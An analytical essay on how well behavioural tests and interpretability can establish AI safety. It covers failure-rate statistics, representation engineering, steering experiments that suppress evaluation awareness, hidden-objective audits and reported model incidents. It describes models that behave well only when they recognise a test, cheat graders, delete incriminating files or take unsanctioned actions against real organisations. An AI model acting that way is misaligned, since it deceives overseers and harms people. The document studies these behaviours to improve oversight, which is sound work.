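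A more general problem is that AI products can change. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on an interdisciplinary workshop, accepts that researchers can show that an AI system works without knowing its mechanism, as they do with drugs. But a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system may change with every update, round of retraining or shift in its data. A hospital can deal with much of this by freezing a diagnostic model and testing each new version. This helps less with an agent, whose behaviour also depends on the websites, files and other software it encounters.

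Outcomes can be hard to measure even when a test produces a clear score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This did not show whether o3 could help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, so researchers ran a randomised controlled trial, much as they would in medicine. METR warns that such studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

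Drugs and AI agents differ most on the last condition in the table. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls it the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping. Car makers can mostly test a car, fix what goes wrong and test it again, but an intelligent agent may only appear to behave well in a test.

### How much a clean test proves

An invented example shows how far testing can go when every condition holds. Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 independent tasks, drawn from the same mix as its real work, and see no dangerous failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

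p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%.

If the failure rate were above 0.1%, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can take 0.1% as a 95% upper bound. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to eight real sets of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. The tests detect more frequent failures much more reliably. A model that fails once in a hundred prompts would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on a set of just 299.

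In practice, test prompts are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. If each template yields m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tasks in the example would be worth only about 880.

Testers can learn more from each attempt by trying to make a model misbehave. Kaur gives the example of a team whose attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one full attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Ordinary prompts might have to produce about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But the team can measure its success rate against unsafe models only by practising on a model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur finds that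 laboratories almost never report that rate.

No number of trials is enough if the agent behaves differently in use, or if its real tasks are unlike its test tasks. An agent that fails in one use out of ten, but never when it recognises a test, would pass 3,000 trials or 3 million if it recognised them all. Kaur notes that a test without failures puts no upper limit on harm in use unless there is some reason to think that test and use are alike.

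London's argument therefore works well for a diagnostic model with a fixed task, but poorly for rare catastrophes caused by a general-purpose agent. That doesn't mean developers must reverse-engineer the agent. Worden would surround a neural network with controls that keep its users safe whatever the network does, and Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight in high-risk uses. Both proposals depend on understanding the controls and the setting rather than the network.

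Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, take a similar view from safety engineering. They argue that a well-justified decision to deploy a frontier model requires sufficient understanding of the decision, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. This understanding can rest on simplified models if they are true enough for the decision. The standard rises with the stakes, and they say that reaching aviation's very high reliability takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

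### What a doctor knows about lithium

The philosopher Berman Chan objects that lithium is less of a black box than London suggests. A doctor who prescribes it may not know how it works, but does know which facts about the patient matter, such as unstable moods. The doctor can look up the age and sex of the people in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. When an opaque AI system recommends a treatment, the doctor may have no idea which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan would let doctors use such systems only when they can confirm the advice independently, or when a patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose.

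Most of his reasons concern patient care. Patients who understand a diagnosis are more likely to accept it and keep up with treatment, and giving them an explanation respects their dignity and their right to choose. These are good reasons for doctors to want explanations, but they have little to do with whether an AI system is safe, since an extremely reliable system could still leave a patient with unanswered questions.

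A doctor who knows which facts matter can judge whether a lithium trial applies to a particular patient. Developers similarly have to judge whether their safety tests still apply when someone puts an agent to a new use, which is hard if even capital letters might change what the agent does. They would need to know what the agent's behaviour depends on, but they would not need a full account of its mechanism, any more than the doctor needs one for lithium.

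## What evidence from inside a model adds to behavioural tests

A model that recognises tests can pass any number of them and still misbehave in use. Amodei bases his case for interpretability on the risk that training could produce a deceptive model that does this. He compares testing such a model from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. The argument also assumes that a model can easily fake its answers but that faking the processing that produces them would be much harder, a premise Neel Nanda explains more fully than Amodei does. If this is right, developers need an independent check on a powerful model's internals before they can trust it.

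Amodei adds the condition that developers treat interpretability like a test set, which they usually keep out of training because a model that has practised on the test questions can pass without having learned anything general. If they train a model until a deception detector stops going off, they may only have taught it to deceive in ways the detector misses. Repeatedly checking the detector and adjusting the training each time would do the same thing more slowly, so he would limit that too.

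### Nanda's and Segerie's objections

Nanda calls this argument an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that it holds only behavioural tests to a strict standard. Neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can rule out deception. Researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand for that result to be reassuring.

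He also thinks behavioural testers have more options than the argument implies. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can have another model read it. They can also edit the reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded that it is not in a test. They can put the same questions to many copies that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. He would add interpretability to these methods, but doubts that even the combination would be highly reliable against an AI far smarter than people. As Nanda acknowledged in a correction, Amodei does not call interpretability the only reliable path, so the two disagree mainly about how reliable it can become.

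Some invented numbers show what an imperfect layer is worth. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 30%. If the two fail independently, both miss only

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

But if the internal check catches only models that the behavioural tests would have caught, 20% still get through. A mediocre internal check is therefore well worth having if it fails for different reasons than the behavioural tests do. Amodei's rule against training on the internal check helps keep those reasons different.

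In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objected that other methods would probably do better than interpretability, especially at detecting deception. If DeepMind ever announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he expected that it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting.

Segerie also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose argument challenges the premise about faking. A deceptive model does not have to be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it, just as a factory cleaning robot does not need a plan for waking up in a jungle. It may behave well because that is a good policy while someone is watching, and work out what to do with an opportunity only when it gets one. Researchers could then read its processing perfectly and find no plan to deceive, because the model would not have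 formed one yet.

Richard Ngo, commenting on Segerie's post, strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science, arguing that breakthroughs make things possible that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason to keep funding the research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide now whether to release a model.

### Representation engineering step by step

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out the top-down method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

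Researchers first write pairs of prompts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible, such as the same question with an instruction to answer honestly and with an instruction to lie. They run both prompts, record the model's activations at the same place, and subtract one set from the other. The topic of the question affects both sets, so most of its influence cancels out. They repeat this for between 5 and 128 examples and combine the differences into a single direction, v. The simplest way is to average them, though Zou and colleagues mostly use a statistical method that finds the main direction in which the differences vary.

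To read the property in a new activation R, researchers multiply R and v number by number and add up the results. To control it, they use v as a steering vector, which changes the activation to

R′ = R ± αv.

The number α sets how strong the change is.

A model with only two activations might produce (5, 1) and (5, 7) when it answers two questions honestly, and (1, 2) and (1, 6) when it lies in answer to the same questions. Subtracting the lying activations from the honest ones gives (4, −1) and (4, 1), which average to v = (4, 0). If an answer's score is the dot product of its activations with v, both honest answers score 20 and both lies score 4. A new answer with activations (2, 3) scores 8, which is closer to the lies. Adding half of v changes (2, 3) to (4, 3), which scores 16 and is closer to the honest answers.

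Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% correct under the standard method, which takes the answer each model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers instead picked the answer that scored highest along a direction for truth, the average rose to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The models evidently contained information about which answers were true that the standard method did not reveal. However, asking the models how true each answer was raised the average to 47%, so about half of the improvement was available without looking inside, much as Segerie would expect. In a separate experiment, steering the models towards honesty raised their standard accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, then the best result on the test.

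A high score along a direction in a model's activations shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues recommend also changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. They warn that a direction that works for reading the activations may not work for controlling the behaviour. They also distinguish honesty from truth, since an honest model can be wrong.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still divides the method into reading and control. The linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests is closely related. The AI Frontiers essay lists later work in which Hendrycks and his colleagues used representation engineering to make models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attacks, although these are the group's reports on its own method. Segerie doubted that steering vectors offered much more than clever prompting, or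 that anyone could use them reliably against deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team also warns that a lie detector might learn to catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and so could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

Representation engineering supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding, if such understanding means tracing circuits. The method is an alternative to reverse-engineering, but it depends just as much on access to the model's internals, because someone who can only send prompts and read answers cannot compute v or subtract it.

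### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it tested the model on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while the earlier Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on the model's testing, describes how researchers investigated whether this awareness explained the good behaviour.

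The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, as in representation engineering. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second as an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time and ran the honeypots again. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most of the 14, the rate was between 0 and 5%.

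Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same size as the ten they had chosen. None of these caused any misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what the developers intended. That makes a rate of 8 or 9 in 100 very unlikely to be luck, even though it was the highest of 14 results. The control is less convincing for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those to a standard size. According to the DeepMind team, the most effective direction was one of these four.

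The effect also depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the directions raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero after the subtraction.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. The DeepMind team overstates the results when it says that Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, and that the original tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. The 8% is the highest rate from 14 directions on one test, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. Even with the most effective direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, so some of its improvement was probably real.

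Anthropic's researchers could not say why the steering worked. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. The researchers suggest that the steering may have led the model to take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. They also point out that recognising a test could make a model behave better by reminding it of its principles, without any deceptive plan.

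Even so, Anthropic learned something from the experiment that its behavioural tests had not shown. In the scenario with the files, the unaltered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test, yet its behaviour changed when the researchers subtracted a direction for testing. This suggests that evaluation awareness can affect a model that doesn't express it. Editing the model's written reasoning, as Nanda proposes, would not help much if the awareness never appears there. The researchers still needed behavioural evidence, because the model's remarks had first made them suspect evaluation awareness, and they measured the effect of steering by counting the model's actions.

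### A search for a planted objective

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. This was a harder kind of search because the teams did not know what they were looking for. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding problems nobody suspects than to detecting harmful requests. A team that suspects dishonesty can compare the model's activations on honest and dishonest prompts. A team that doesn't know what to look for can instead look through the list of features an autoencoder produces. The DeepMind team had deprioritised sparse autoencoders but still considers them a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, and gives extracting a hidden goal as an example.

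Behavioural methods were powerful in the same exercise. One was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. This may work less well on commercial models, because companies train them much more thoroughly to give reassuring answers. The teams had different levels of access to the model, so their successes do not show which method was best.

The exercise is good evidence that partial understanding can help people find a fault, because the organisers knew what the fault was and could check the teams' answers. It is much weaker evidence that an audit could show that a model has no faults. Anthropic asked the teams what was wrong with this model, which is an easier question than whether anything is wrong.

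### Fixes that nobody fully understands

The DeepMind team took the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example for its own work. Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, yet a steering vector from a single pair of prompts made a broken test informative again. The team concluded that partial understanding had been enough. Its new approach is to choose a measurable task related to safety, try the simplest methods first and use more complicated ones only if those fail. The team still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet, but wants people to judge it by its results on such tasks.

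Leo Gao answers in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. He compares it to repairing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know which changes would break it. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers have to beat simple behavioural methods on every task, they will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

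Gao's argument is strongest for the steering vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, because developers use it to check their behavioural tests. One reply is that doctors don't understand lithium but would notice if it stopped helping patients, and developers could likewise retest the vector on every new model. But if the vector no longer suppressed evaluation awareness in some future model, that model would still behave perfectly in the honeypots, and the developer would see the same result as if it were safe.

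Developers can reduce this danger without fully understanding the mechanism. The DeepMind team notes that researchers can now deliberately train evaluation awareness into an open model and study it. Since they know how that model behaves when it does not treat its situation as a test, they can check whether a steering vector reveals that behaviour. They would still have to assume that the awareness they trained in resembles awareness that arises in ordinary training, and a better understanding of the mechanism would help them judge whether it does.

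### System cards and METR's review in 2026

Evaluation awareness has since become a routine problem. Willison quotes Anthropic explaining why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it did not say so. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

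In coding exercises where a model had a good chance of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This awareness almost never appeared in the model's writing, so researchers could see it only with interpretability tools. It affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself.

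Observing behaviour still revealed the most alarming problems. During cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody needed to look inside the model to discover this, as Segerie would have predicted. Internal evidence helps show what the model knew. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that when the model acts recklessly to achieve a user's goal, its internals indicate that it knows it is doing something it should not. This evidence makes innocent error a less likely explanation.

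Newer Claude models behaved better when testers repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Counting attacks cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would reduce the number of attacks in a test. Suppressing evaluation awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, could help to distinguish the two.

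In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents like these in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the full argument, including the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

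METR's researchers examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that their best guess was that the risk was low. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A more capable model would weaken their main reason for thinking the risk low, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
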